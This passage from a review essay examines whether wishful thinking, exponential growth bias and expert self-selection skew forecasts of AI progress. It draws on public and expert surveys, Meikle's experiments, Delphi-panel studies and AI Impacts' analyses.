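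Across people, the correlation between how likely the public thought the scenarios were and how much they valued them was .04, with a narrow interval, so a sizeable link is unlikely to have been missed by chance. This figure combines two opposing patterns. In the same sample, people who thought the scenarios more likely saw more benefit in them (a correlation of .14) and also more risk to themselves (.21). Benefit raises the value people give to a scenario and risk lowers it, so the two almost cancel out. The simplest explanation is that some people think AI will be powerful and therefore expect more of everything from it, good and bad. Some respondents may also tend to choose the high end of any scale.

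The link between risk and likelihood is the opposite of what desirability bias would produce. But these figures average over very different outcomes, so they could hide a bias that affects only some people or some scenarios. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, chosen at random. Someone given surveillance, warfare and loneliness would have a low average value rating for reasons unrelated to their attitude, which adds noise and pulls the correlation towards zero.

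The experts rated the same number of statements, and their correlation was still .39. Experts who valued the scenarios more also tended to expect them more, and the difference from the public is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. As a group, the experts also gave higher ratings than the public for both likelihood (+25 against +13) and value (−4 against −20). These results fit desirability bias, but self-selection into the field or greater knowledge of AI could also produce them.

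The expert sample has its own weaknesses. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own academic contacts and by emailing authors and conference speakers. They approached about 450 people, of whom 139 started the survey. Most of the final 119 worked in Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. If researchers who were excited about AI were more willing to take part, the averages would be too high, but that alone would not create a correlation within the group.

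In the smaller 2023 study, people who trusted AI more thought the scenarios were more likely (.20) but rated them as less good (−.25). This looks like the opposite of wishful thinking, and it is hard to see why people who distrust AI would welcome its effects more. The larger survey gives little reason to rely on this result. In that survey, people who felt better prepared to understand and use AI rated its effects as better (.22) and slightly more likely (.09), as we would expect. This is only a partial check, because readiness and trust are different traits. The 2023 sample was also young, two-thirds women, and recruited through email and social media.

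### Evidence from who expects which future

The Swedish survey did not ask people what they wanted, but we can guess for most of the outcomes it covered. Very few people want mass unemployment, and almost everyone would welcome medical breakthroughs. Fors Connolly and colleagues used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, and found three groups.

| Expected outcome | Optimists (47%) | Ambivalent (42%) | Sceptics (11%) |
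|---|---|---|---|
| Medical breakthroughs | 96% | 81% | 33% |
| Better living standards | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Mass unemployment | 21% | 70% | 8% |
| Deterioration of democracy | 14% | 69% | 28% |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 11% | 65% | Low |

The first group expected the good outcomes and mostly dismissed the bad ones, which might be wishful thinking. But the second group was almost as large and expected several things its members surely did not want, which wishful thinking can't explain. Across the whole sample, about as many people expected mass unemployment (41%) as better living standards (40%).

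People with more education were more likely to be optimists. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that less educated people may doubt that AI's benefits will reach them. If so, the difference reflects what each group has learned from its own circumstances, and an optimistic forecast need not be wishful thinking. People who said they knew a lot about AI were more likely to be optimists than sceptics. Men were more likely than women to be ambivalent rather than optimistic. This is surprising because men usually view AI more favourably than women do in surveys, including those by Pew and by Zhang and Dafoe.

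The dates that Swedes gave are more informative. For every pair of outcomes, among people who expected both, those who gave an early date for one also tended to give an early date for the other, with correlations from .37 to .70. The correlation between mass unemployment and better living standards, for example, was .59. People seem to have had a general sense of how fast AI would change things and applied it to good and bad outcomes alike. If they had mainly given early dates to good outcomes and late dates to bad ones, those who expected better living standards soon should have expected mass unemployment late.

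Wishes may still have a smaller effect. The correlations average .56 for pairs of outcomes that are both good or both bad, counting uncontrollable superintelligence as bad, and .45 for pairs with one good and one bad outcome. We would expect roughly this difference if hopes and fears shifted the dates a little. But predictions for similar outcomes may also be correlated for other reasons, such as a belief that unemployment would damage democracy. Some respondents may also have ticked the same box several times to finish the survey.

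### Comparing whole groups

Experts and the public differ clearly in how they feel about AI, so comparing them is an obvious way to look for a bias, but the results vary with the comparison. In the German studies, the experts liked the scenarios more than the public did and thought them more likely. In the American survey of 2018, the public was less positive about HLMI than AI researchers were, but predicted a much earlier date for it.

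Americans were divided on whether anyone should develop HLMI, with 31% in favour and 27% against. More of them expected it to be harmful in the long run (34%) than good (just over a quarter), and 12% thought it could be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction. GovAI scored both groups' views on a scale from −2 to 2, on which the public averaged −0.17 and the researchers 0.08. The public was less favourable but expected HLMI 35 years sooner than the researchers, which is the reverse of desirability bias.

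The same reversal appears within the American sample. People with experience of computer science or programming were more supportive of HLMI than others. But people with a degree in computer science or engineering gave it, on average, a 48% chance of arriving by 2028, compared with 55% among everyone else. The two groups overlap but are not identical, and only 195 people had such degrees. Still, technical knowledge seems to have made people somewhat keener on HLMI and a little more doubtful that it would come soon.

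Groups that differ in their hopes also differ in what they know, who they work with and how they read the question, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a wish. Comparing remainders would remove more of these differences, because it tests whether the same person thinks the particular scenarios they like are more likely. Brauner's team analysed averages for each statement and each person and did not compare remainders, but it has published the raw data, so other researchers could. Even a clear link would not show whether the liking or the expectation came first.

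## Experiments on whether unwelcome outcomes are judged less likely

Experiments that randomly assign people a preference can show whether preferences change forecasts. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly with card games and contests. More recently, Nathan Meikle, a business researcher, applied the idea to forecasts of AI.

### Cards, trivia questions and football

Krizan and Windschitl found only 30 such experiments for their 2007 review, although wishful thinking is a popular idea. In *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), they sorted the experiments by kind of event and kind of answer.

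| | People predicted what would happen | People judged how likely it was |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance, such as card draws | 14 studies: strong and consistent bias | 9 studies: no bias |
| Other events, such as contests and share prices | No studies | 7 studies: some bias overall, but very uneven |

In the card experiments, people know what share of a deck is marked. They predict a marked card more often when it would win them money than when it would lose them money. But when experimenters ask for the probability of a marked card, people give much the same answer in both cases.

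In follow-up experiments by Windschitl (2010), the bias in card predictions remained when a computer gave the instructions, so that no experimenter could hint at the expected answer. The bias almost vanished when people predicted the answers to trivia questions, and began to return only when the questions were so hard that both possible answers seemed equally plausible. Krizan and Windschitl concluded that people with no basis for a prediction tend to guess the outcome they hope for.

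This also helps explain why paying for accuracy did not usually reduce the bias in card experiments. The bias is largest when half the deck is marked. Either guess is then equally likely to be right, so a hopeful guess loses people no money on average. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether people would give up a wishful forecast that cost them money.

Massey, Simmons and Armor ran a harder test, collecting American football fans' predictions throughout a season. The fans had a financial incentive to be accurate and regularly saw from the results where they had been wrong. They were still too optimistic about their favourite teams, as much after four months as after four weeks. The researchers could not assign the fans' loyalties, but they compared predictions across match-ups and preferences to separate the effect of wanting a win from other causes.

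Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu ran a series of experiments in 1995 and repeatedly failed to find that people gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they wanted. Krizan and Windschitl describe a proposal by Joachim Vosgerau that people with a stake in an outcome can mistake their own agitation for a sign that the outcome is likely. This would raise their estimates for outcomes they dread as well as those they hope for.

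Most AI forecasts are dates or probabilities for events that are not pure chance, and experiments have given the least consistent results for forecasts of this kind. But wishes have affected guesses most clearly, and someone who knows little about AI can hardly do more than guess about the year 2080.

### What people thought machines could do

*Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle's 2018 doctoral dissertation, reports six studies that tested two explanations for why people might misjudge AI. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. The other is motivated reasoning, which would lead people to reject the consequences of AI that they dislike. The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks, and each received between 10 and 30 cents.

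In September 2017, in Study 1, he asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or when they had first done it. Participants could also answer "never".

| Tasks | State of the technology, according to Meikle | Median answers | Share answering "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win an image-matching contest, identify types of cancer, beat a poker professional, check legal documents for errors | Done between 2015 and 2017 | 2020 to 2030 | 5–15% |
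| Write music, news articles and computer programs, and translate, all to a human standard | Arguably done | 2025 to 2030 | 15–30% |
| Host a game show, organise a fundraiser, write a blockbuster screenplay, found a religion | Not done | 2030 to "never" | 26–73% |

Most participants did not know that machines had already done the first four tasks. For example, the program Libratus had beaten four poker professionals that year, but the median participant expected this to happen in 2020. However, the median answer was a future date for all 12 tasks. Someone who simply assumed that machines could do none of them would look ignorant about the first four and well informed about the last four.

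The result also doesn't show why people were wrong. They may have missed the news, which can happen without a bias about growth or a dislike of AI. Some of the verdicts are debatable too. Meikle's evidence on cancer is mainly about IBM's Watson system, which recommended the same treatments as doctors in 99% of cases, but recommending a treatment is a different task from identifying the type of cancer.

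Study 2 tested whether laypeople expected slower progress than experts did. Meikle asked each of 388 people one of two questions that researchers had already put to experts. One was Müller and Bostrom's question about HLMI, which they defined as machines that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The other, which 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence had answered, was about a one-hour Turing test.

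| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, laypeople | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| HLMI, experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test, laypeople | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test, experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Meikle had predicted that laypeople would give later dates than experts, but they did not. The experts' 2045 is probably the midpoint of a range, since Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, the same as the laypeople's answer. The experts had replied four to eight years earlier, and Meikle could not test the differences statistically because he did not have their individual answers. But many of those experts had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and people who attend them tend to expect it early. If either of Meikle's two biases had a large effect on laypeople's dates, those dates should have been later than the experts'.

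Meikle thought the experts, rather than the laypeople, might have been wrong. He still believed the pace of change would surprise laypeople, citing self-driving cars. In a pilot study of 100 people, the median participant expected self-driving cars to drive 90% of the miles in the United States by 2055. Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, had told him this would probably not happen until 2025 or 2030, and considered himself more pessimistic than most experts. 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all those miles, so the laypeople's forecast may prove closer.

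### Exponential growth bias

In Study 3, Meikle asked 455 people to imagine putting $1 in a bank at a fixed annual return and to estimate, without calculating, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six rates.

| Annual return | Correct amount after 20 years | Share who guessed too low | Correct amount after 40 years | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
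| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At interest rates of 250% and 500%, at least 94% of people guessed too low. At 10%, the median error after 20 years was $3.73, the same error as answering $3.00. A person would get $3.00 by adding ten cents a year and ignoring compound interest.

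Meikle measured accuracy by the size of the error in dollars, which usually grows with the correct answer even if people are no worse at estimating. But the errors also grew relative to the correct answer. If the median errors came from guesses that were too low, as most were, the typical estimate of the amount after 20 years was about 45% of the correct figure at a 10% return, 24% at 25%, and 1% at 50%.

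Many other studies have found the same bias. In the first study in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. Their estimates rose almost in a straight line, and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, people underestimated the growth by 46%. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the bias occurs even among people with advanced mathematical training.

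Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In the experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of people who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, but they made the same mistake themselves. Giving them the doubling time instead of a daily percentage helped. Even a 2024 University of Kansas press release about Meikle's later work, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as "more than 184 billion dollars", when the correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

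The bias could make technology forecasts far too late. If a quantity grows by a fraction *g* each year and must become *K* times larger, the true waiting time and the time expected by someone who adds the same amount every year are

true wait = ln *K* / ln(1 + *g*)

expected wait = (*K* − 1) / *g*

For something that doubles every year and must grow a hundredfold, the true wait is 6.6 years and the expected wait is 99.

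To apply this to AI, a forecaster needs a measure of ability that grows by a steady percentage and a level at which machines count as human. Computing power has grown that way for decades, but doubling a chip's power does not make a machine twice as good at nursing. The participants in Study 2 were probably not extrapolating any quantity, which may be why the dates they predicted were not too late.

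Exponential growth bias should also delay forecasts of welcome and unwelcome outcomes equally, because people make the same error whatever is growing. Someone who underestimates AI for this reason will expect both the medical advances and the job losses later than they actually come. To show motivated reasoning as well, Meikle had to find a difference between forecasts of welcome and unwelcome outcomes.

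### Agreement with unwelcome claims

In Study 4, Meikle let 802 participants choose their own assumptions. They picked one of six statements about relative intelligence, ranging from humans being a million times more intelligent than computers to the reverse. They then chose how fast computers were improving: 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% a year. Meikle showed them what their two answers implied after fifty years. For example, someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and chose 50% growth was told that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the result on a scale from 1 to 7.

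Half the participants saw the word "chimpanzee" wherever the others saw "human". Meikle reasoned that people would mind computers overtaking humans more than computers overtaking chimpanzees. Average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group, a statistically significant but small difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Both averages were above the midpoint of 4, so both groups agreed on average.

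As Meikle had predicted, the gap was larger among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, at 4.31 against 4.89. It makes sense to look at these people separately because lower growth rates may not produce an unwelcome outcome. Someone who thinks humans are 100 times more intelligent than computers and chooses 1% growth will find that humans are still about 60 times more intelligent after fifty years. At 50% or more, computers end up more intelligent than humans from every starting point on the list.

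But these 318 people were selected by their own answers, given after they had read the word "human" or "chimpanzee", rather than at random. If the word affected who chose a high rate, the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the comparison is no longer a true experiment. Being 600,000 times more intelligent than a chimpanzee is also less remarkable than being 600,000 times more intelligent than a person, so even a neutral judge might doubt it less. Participants could allow for this in their starting assumptions, but Meikle does not report whether the two groups saw similar figures as a result.

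For Study 5, he wrote three versions of four claims and showed each of 639 people one version of all four.

| Neutral claim | Pleasant addition | Unpleasant addition |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most tasks that people can do today | People will be free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
| By 2040 all cars on the road will drive themselves | People can sleep, eat or watch films in their cars | People may no longer drive |
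| By 2080 computers will be far more capable than people in every way | Computers can solve problems such as world hunger | Computers can govern people |
| By 2080 robots will develop meaningful relationships with people | Robots will be companions for lonely people | Robot friends will partly replace human friends |

Participants wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if a claim were true, then rated how much they agreed with the claim. The average rating was 4.16 for neutral versions of the claims, 4.15 for pleasant versions and 3.66 for unpleasant ones. The unpleasant versions scored about 0.4 standard deviations below the other two, and the gap remained after controlling for participants' general optimism.

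Study 6 varied whether the future described was pleasant or unpleasant and how fast the number of affected jobs would grow. The 909 participants first wrote about a hobby they lacked time for. They then read an estimate that computers and robots would "help humans complete" or "replace humans in" 50,000 American jobs by 2018. The number would then rise each year by another 50,000, by 10% or by 50%. After writing about the good or bad consequences, they rated a claim about when machines would affect essentially all jobs. In the pleasant version, machines would help people do those jobs and bring widespread prosperity, while in the unpleasant version they would replace people and bring unemployment and poverty.

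Average agreement was 4.09 for the pleasant version and 3.48 for the unpleasant one. People also agreed less at the fastest growth rate (3.63) than at the slowest (3.99). Meikle had expected faster growth to reduce agreement more for the unpleasant version, but he found no significant evidence of this. He noted that a larger sample might have revealed it.

### Whether the participants judged the same event

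Taken at face value, Studies 5 and 6 show that people discount bad news about AI. But "thus creating mass unemployment" is a further prediction, and not just an unpleasant way of describing the first one. If *A* is the claim about machines and *B* is the added consequence,

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* if *A*)

Suppose a woman with no feelings about AI thinks there is a 60% chance that machines will be able to do most human tasks by 2060. If they can, she sees a 90% chance that people will have more freedom and a 50% chance of mass unemployment. She should then give a 54% chance that machines gain this ability and people have more freedom, and a 30% chance that machines gain it and mass unemployment follows. The difference looks like wishful thinking, but it arises only because she sees ways to avoid mass unemployment: governments might find other work for people, or companies might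 choose not to use the machines.

The same logic makes it harder to interpret the finding that pleasant additions did not raise agreement. These additions were also further predictions, so they should have lowered agreement a little, and a small boost from hope could have cancelled this out. Still, Study 5 gives no direct evidence that people believed a claim more because it was attractive. Desirability bias in its usual form predicts this effect as well as lower belief in unwelcome claims.

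Meikle's data could partly separate these explanations. If robots develop meaningful relationships with people, it almost follows that they will replace human friends "to some degree". It is much less obvious that highly capable computers would govern people. If the extra prediction explains the results, the gap should be small for the friendship claim and large for the government claim, but Meikle reports only the average of the four.

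The problem is worse in Study 6, where the two groups judged different events. Computers already help with many jobs, so it is easier to believe that they will one day help with nearly all jobs than to believe that they will replace the workers. Someone with no preference between these futures would still have good reason to rate the first as more likely.

The three growth rates also came with different deadlines, which were 4516 for the slowest, 2101 for the middle one and 2055 for the fastest. People may have agreed more with the slow version simply because it allowed far more time. The 2055 deadline doesn't follow from the figures participants had read, since 50,000 jobs growing by 50% a year would pass the total of 125 million jobs by about 2038.

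Extending the deadline by 2,461 years raised agreement by only 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, while changing the consequences moved it by 0.61 points. If participants had been rating probability, the extra time should have made a large difference. Some may instead have rated whether they approved of the future described, especially after spending several minutes writing about its good or bad side. For example, a person who marks "disagree" beside a claim that computers will govern humans may mean that computers should not govern humans.

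All three studies therefore measured agreement. None asked for a probability, and only Study 2 asked for dates. Laypeople in that study gave HLMI an even chance by 2040, which is hard to reconcile with Meikle's comment in the University of Kansas press release that people expect AI not to overtake human intelligence because they would dislike it.

*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page article by Meikle and Bonner (2024), covers the same subject. According to the University of Kansas, it is based on two experiments, and participants rejected unwelcome implications even when they had chosen the growth rate themselves, as in Study 4. One sample question asked people to imagine that AI equalled human intelligence in twenty years and to say how positive they felt about it, which is better than assuming that everyone would dislike it.

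### Reading evidence about AI

A German study avoids one weakness of Meikle's work because its questions had correct answers. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, gave people small tables of invented results and asked which of two options had performed better. In one experiment, 1,692 German adults judged results about parking permits. In another, 2,464 judged results about self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

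In one table, 348 people were satisfied and 98 dissatisfied when clerks handled their permits, compared with 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied when AI did. More people were satisfied with the clerks, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, at 83% against 78%. Other participants saw the numbers reversed, so that the clerks had the higher rate. A comparison group saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which gave them no reason to prefer either answer.

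Everyone had already completed a questionnaire about their attitude to AI. In the comparison group, this attitude made no difference to how well people read the permit table. When the labels mentioned AI, people were about 20 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to choose the correct answer if it strongly fitted their attitude, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly conflicted with it. The results for self-driving cars were similar. When the topic was prisoners, an unwelcome result made people less accurate, but a welcome one did not make them more accurate.

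Hemesath and Tepe also tested whether people's views on regulating AI had the same effect. These views clearly affected only the predictions about prisoners, where an unwelcome result reduced accuracy by up to 15 points. General feelings about AI had a more consistent effect than views on regulation.

This is better evidence of bias than Studies 5 and 6, because people who saw the same numbers gave different answers depending on the labels and their attitudes. But it isn't clear that the differences arose from what people wanted to be true. The attitude questionnaire measures both beliefs, such as whether AI is useful and makes errors, and feelings, such as excitement and discomfort. Someone who can't work out a table but thinks AI is usually reliable has a sensible reason to choose the AI.

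Many participants were probably guessing. In the permit experiment, people who saw the labels for clerks and AI chose correctly only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When participants didn't know the answer, their attitudes may have determined which one they chose, as with the hardest trivia questions.

Hemesath and Tepe also raise the possibility that people doubted the source. A person who distrusts an evaluation that contradicts everything they have heard may give it less weight without misreading it. The researchers suggest varying who produced the figures, for example an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank. Their participants were also judging past performance, not forecasting. The bias matters for forecasts if people read real evidence about AI the same way, because enthusiasts and sceptics could then study the same trial and disagree more than before.

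### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would change how much people want an event without changing the event or the evidence. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (Clark, 2026) came close in five experiments with 7,040 people, who read research abstracts that were identical except for how morally welcome their conclusions were. Offended readers were more likely to call the writing incomprehensible and to deny that research could answer the question. But the abstracts made different claims, so readers may have had other reasons to doubt the unwelcome ones.

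An experiment on AI forecasts could have every participant read the same page of evidence and forecast the same milestone, such as whether a robot will pass a specified laundry-folding test within a year. The experimenter would promise a randomly chosen third of them $50 if the robot passes, another third $50 if it fails, and the rest nothing either way. Everyone would give a probability and the year by which they think success is 50% likely, and the experimenter could score the probabilities a year later.

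Participants should also earn money for accuracy, but someone who will receive $50 if the robot passes might then state a low probability as insurance, to collect the accuracy payment if it fails. The experimenter can remove this incentive by paying each person for either the outcome or accuracy, never both, and drawing lots at the end to decide which.

Fifty dollars is a weak substitute for the fear of losing a career, so a second version of the experiment could ask about a more distant event, such as machines that can do most jobs, and vary only a passage about what would follow. One group would read that the law will require the profits to be shared with displaced workers, another would read that those workers will get no help, and a third would read neither passage. The question would not mention these consequences, so participants would have to predict only the event. The experimenter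 would also need to ask participants how much they want the event, and test the passages on other people beforehand to make sure neither seems like evidence about when it will happen.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the probabilities.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Desirability bias | Highest among people who want the event, lowest among people who do not |
| Rejection of bad news only | Lower among people who do not want the event, with no difference between the other two groups |
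| Agitation mistaken for likelihood | Higher in both groups with a stake than in the group without one |
| Exponential growth bias alone | Too low in all three groups, with no difference between them |

Half of the participants could give a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability. If wishes affected only the yes-or-no answers, as they did with cards, they would matter for headlines that say AI "will" or "won't" arrive but much less for surveys that ask for probabilities.

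The sample would have to be larger than Meikle's. An experimenter needs about 15.7/*d*² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference half as large as the one in Study 5 would take about 400 people per group, where Meikle had about 213. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would take almost 1,600 per group.

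## Expert forecasters: desirability, self-selection and professional interest

Most participants in the experiments on wishful thinking knew little about the events they were predicting. Experts have less need to guess, so their hopes might affect their forecasts less. But experts also tend to care more about the outcome, and they know enough to make a persuasive case for a wide range of dates. If Kunda is right that people can reach a welcome conclusion only when they can justify it, this knowledge could make it easier for experts to forecast the dates they want.

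### Delphi panels and desirable futures

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. The panelists gave desirable projections higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable projections lower ones. By contrast, the laypeople in Meikle's experiments agreed less with bad news but no more with good news.

The panelists could not make the projections come true themselves, so their forecasts didn't merely reflect confidence in their own plans. A desirable projection may still be more likely than an undesirable one, because many people work towards the first and try to prevent the second. An expert with no preference could reasonably consider a new cancer treatment more likely than a new kind of pollution. The evidence of bias is stronger when two panelists judge the same projection and the one who wants it gives the higher probability.

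Ecken and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate, once a survey is over, how far desirability affected its results. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, applied it to their own panel of 110 experts, who had forecast how the COVID-19 pandemic would affect European football. The experts had rated how desirable each development was from 1 to 5, and the procedure adjusts their stated probabilities according to those ratings. A simplified version would be

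adjusted probability = *p* − *b* × (*d* − 3)

where *p* is the stated probability, *d* is the desirability rating, and *b* is the number of percentage points by which stated probabilities rise for each extra point of desirability. Suppose *b* is 5. An expert who loves a projection (5) and gives it 70% comes down to 60%, and one who hates it (1) and gives it 40% goes up to 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 10, and the remaining 10 points must have another source.

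The adjustment assumes that wishes caused the whole link between desirability and probability, so it also removes any part of the link that comes from knowledge. It is therefore best for checking how much a result depends on the panel's preferences. Ecken and colleagues recommend reporting the adjusted results alongside the unadjusted ones. Beiderbeck and colleagues found the full procedure laborious and suggest simpler statistics, such as the correlation between the two ratings, but these can't separate knowledge from wishes either.

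### Whether more rounds remove the bias

Ecken and colleagues found that the bias shrank over successive rounds, though it did not always disappear. Panelists may have learned from each other's reasons, but it could also have shrunk without anyone learning. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, classify desirability bias as a problem of the first estimates. For the later rounds, they list other distortions, namely the bandwagon effect and the tendency to keep a belief despite contrary evidence.

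Suppose an enthusiast gives a projection an 80% probability and a sceptic gives it 40%. Both see the average of 60% and move halfway towards it, to 70% and 50%. This halves the gap between them but leaves the average at 60%. On a panel of only enthusiasts, everyone would say 80%, see an average of 80%, and stay there. Ecken and colleagues warn particularly about panels like this, because decisions may suffer when the experts share a strong wish. Experts drawn from AI companies could easily share one.

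Extra rounds may not bring experts closer together. *Biases in expert judgements in large-scale S&T Delphi Surveys* (Sokolov, Grebenyuk and Urashima, 2025) examined five national surveys from Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Russia. In most cases, answers varied more in the second round than in the first, and experts' ratings of each topic's importance shifted systematically. This does not contradict Ecken's result, because importance is a different judgement from probability, but it is a reason not to count on another round to correct a biased panel.

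### A Delphi study that found no consistent bias

Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues (2022) reached a more encouraging result in *Probability and desirability of future developments*. They analysed a large Delphi survey that helped the European Union plan Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. Participants estimated when various statements about the future would come true, and supported their estimates with arguments. Everyone could see the arguments, ranked by how many people had chosen them.

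Cuhls and colleagues found no link between the number of votes a statement received for "this is desirable" arguments and its forecast date. If wishes pulled dates forward, statements with many of these votes should have had earlier dates. Arguments about feasibility did correlate with the dates, so the method could detect a link when there was one.

This does not refute the earlier study, because the two teams measured different things. Votes for an argument are an indirect measure of how much people want something. Hardly anyone needs to argue that a cure for dementia would be good, so a statement everyone welcomes might attract few such votes. People may also vote for an argument because it is well put or because others dispute it.

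Cuhls and colleagues also compared statements with each other. As in the German surveys, this can hide a bias among people. If the most desirable technologies are also the hardest to build, their forecast dates will be late even when enthusiasts give earlier dates than sceptics for each one.

A forecast date also doesn't show how likely a panelist thinks the event is to happen at all. Two panelists may both write 2040, though one is 90% sure that the event will ever happen and the other only 30%. Wanting the event to happen could make a panelist think it more likely without changing the date they give.

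Finally, the European survey may have reduced the bias it was meant to detect, because participants could read other people's arguments as they answered. Beiderbeck and colleagues deliberately showed their experts two arguments for and two against each statement, partly to limit desirability bias. If reading arguments does limit the bias, the absence of a link could be due to the survey's design and does not show that experts are free of the bias when they forecast alone.

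Neither study was specifically about AI. In the closest comparison, the German survey of academic AI experts, those who valued the scenarios more also thought them more likely. That agrees with Ecken's finding, but the experts' knowledge could also explain it.

### Over-optimism among top specialists

In most Delphi surveys of technology, panelists rate their own knowledge of each topic. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (working paper 2002, journal article 2004) used these ratings from a German survey of 1993 and an Austrian one of 1998. The more panelists said they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, those who worked in business were more optimistic than those who worked in universities or government.

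The result for business looks like self-interest, since companies profit from new products. Tichy attributes the optimism partly to the experts' involvement, but also to their underestimating how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it. Experts can make that mistake whether or not they want the invention to succeed, because an engineer who knows how a device works may know little about training staff, changing regulations or persuading hospitals to buy it.

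In Tichy's results, the optimism was more pronounced for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, which favours this second explanation. If experts were carried away by excitement, we would expect the opposite. These innovations involve the fewest technical difficulties and the most difficulties with people.

There are two reasons for caution. First, self-rated knowledge partly measures confidence, and people who overrate their own knowledge may also overrate a technology's prospects. Second, Tichy wrote too early to check most of the Austrian panel's forecasts, so "optimism" mostly means being more hopeful than other panelists. The more hopeful group can be right, as AI specialists were about mathematics benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

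Delphi forecasts have done poorly in long-run checks. HSE, a university in Moscow, reports in *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* that forecasts of transport technology over the past fifty years were on average no more than 25% accurate, with the worst results in aviation and rail. The researchers attributed this to limitations of the method and the complexity of the sector. Low accuracy alone doesn't show whether the forecasters' hopes caused the errors.

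Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know somewhat less and who work in different kinds of organisation. For forecasts of AI use, at least, this would mean asking hospital managers and factory engineers as well as people who build models.

### Who becomes an AI expert

A group's forecasts can be optimistic even if none of its members is prone to wishful thinking. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who expect human-level machines soon are more likely to work on AGI.

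Suppose the evidence points to human-level AI in 40 years, but temperament leads half of all people to say 25 years and the other half to say 55. If the first half are three times as likely to enter the field, its members will say 32.5 years on average (0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 55). That average would be 7.5 years too early, even though nobody had changed their forecast to match what they wanted. But if the evidence pointed to 25 years, the same selection would make the field's average more accurate than the public's, which would still be 40.

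In the collected predictions, the median person working on AGI was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher working on other things. Those other researchers were more optimistic than people outside AI, although the samples were small. Selection would produce differences in this direction, but AI Impacts accepts that expertise is hard to rule out as the cause. People who work on AGI may know something that other researchers don't.

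AI Impacts also suggested that the selection bias was probably no larger than the gaps between the groups. But if studying AGI closely makes people expect it later, the bias would be larger than the gap, because selection would have had to offset this effect and still produce the gap.

Selection distorts an overall forecast only if the optimistic group is overrepresented, as it was in the surveys AI Impacts had recorded. Of these, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those at AGI researchers specifically. AI Impacts concluded that the combined predictions were probably too early by on the order of decades.

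Later surveys make such a large correction look risky. The AGI researchers' median date in the old data was 2033. Adding two decades would have given 2053, but by December 2024 the date in the AI Impacts survey of the whole field had come down to 2042. These are still forecasts, and the later survey may have attracted optimists too, but the change shows that a group can look biased because it noticed something early.

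Experts also choose whether to publish a prediction. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Kaj Sotala suggested that experts who volunteer a forecast may differ from those who give one in a survey. His only evidence was Donald Michie's poll from the early 1970s, in which one of 63 specialists expected adult-level AI within ten years, far fewer than the famous predictions of the time suggest.

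### Hopes, fears and dates among AI researchers

AI researchers have mixed views about the effects of AI. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that HLMI would one day exist and to assign probabilities to outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

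They also disagree about how fast AI should develop. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. A shared wish therefore can't easily explain their forecast dates for HLMI, though this question didn't cover when they wanted HLMI to arrive.

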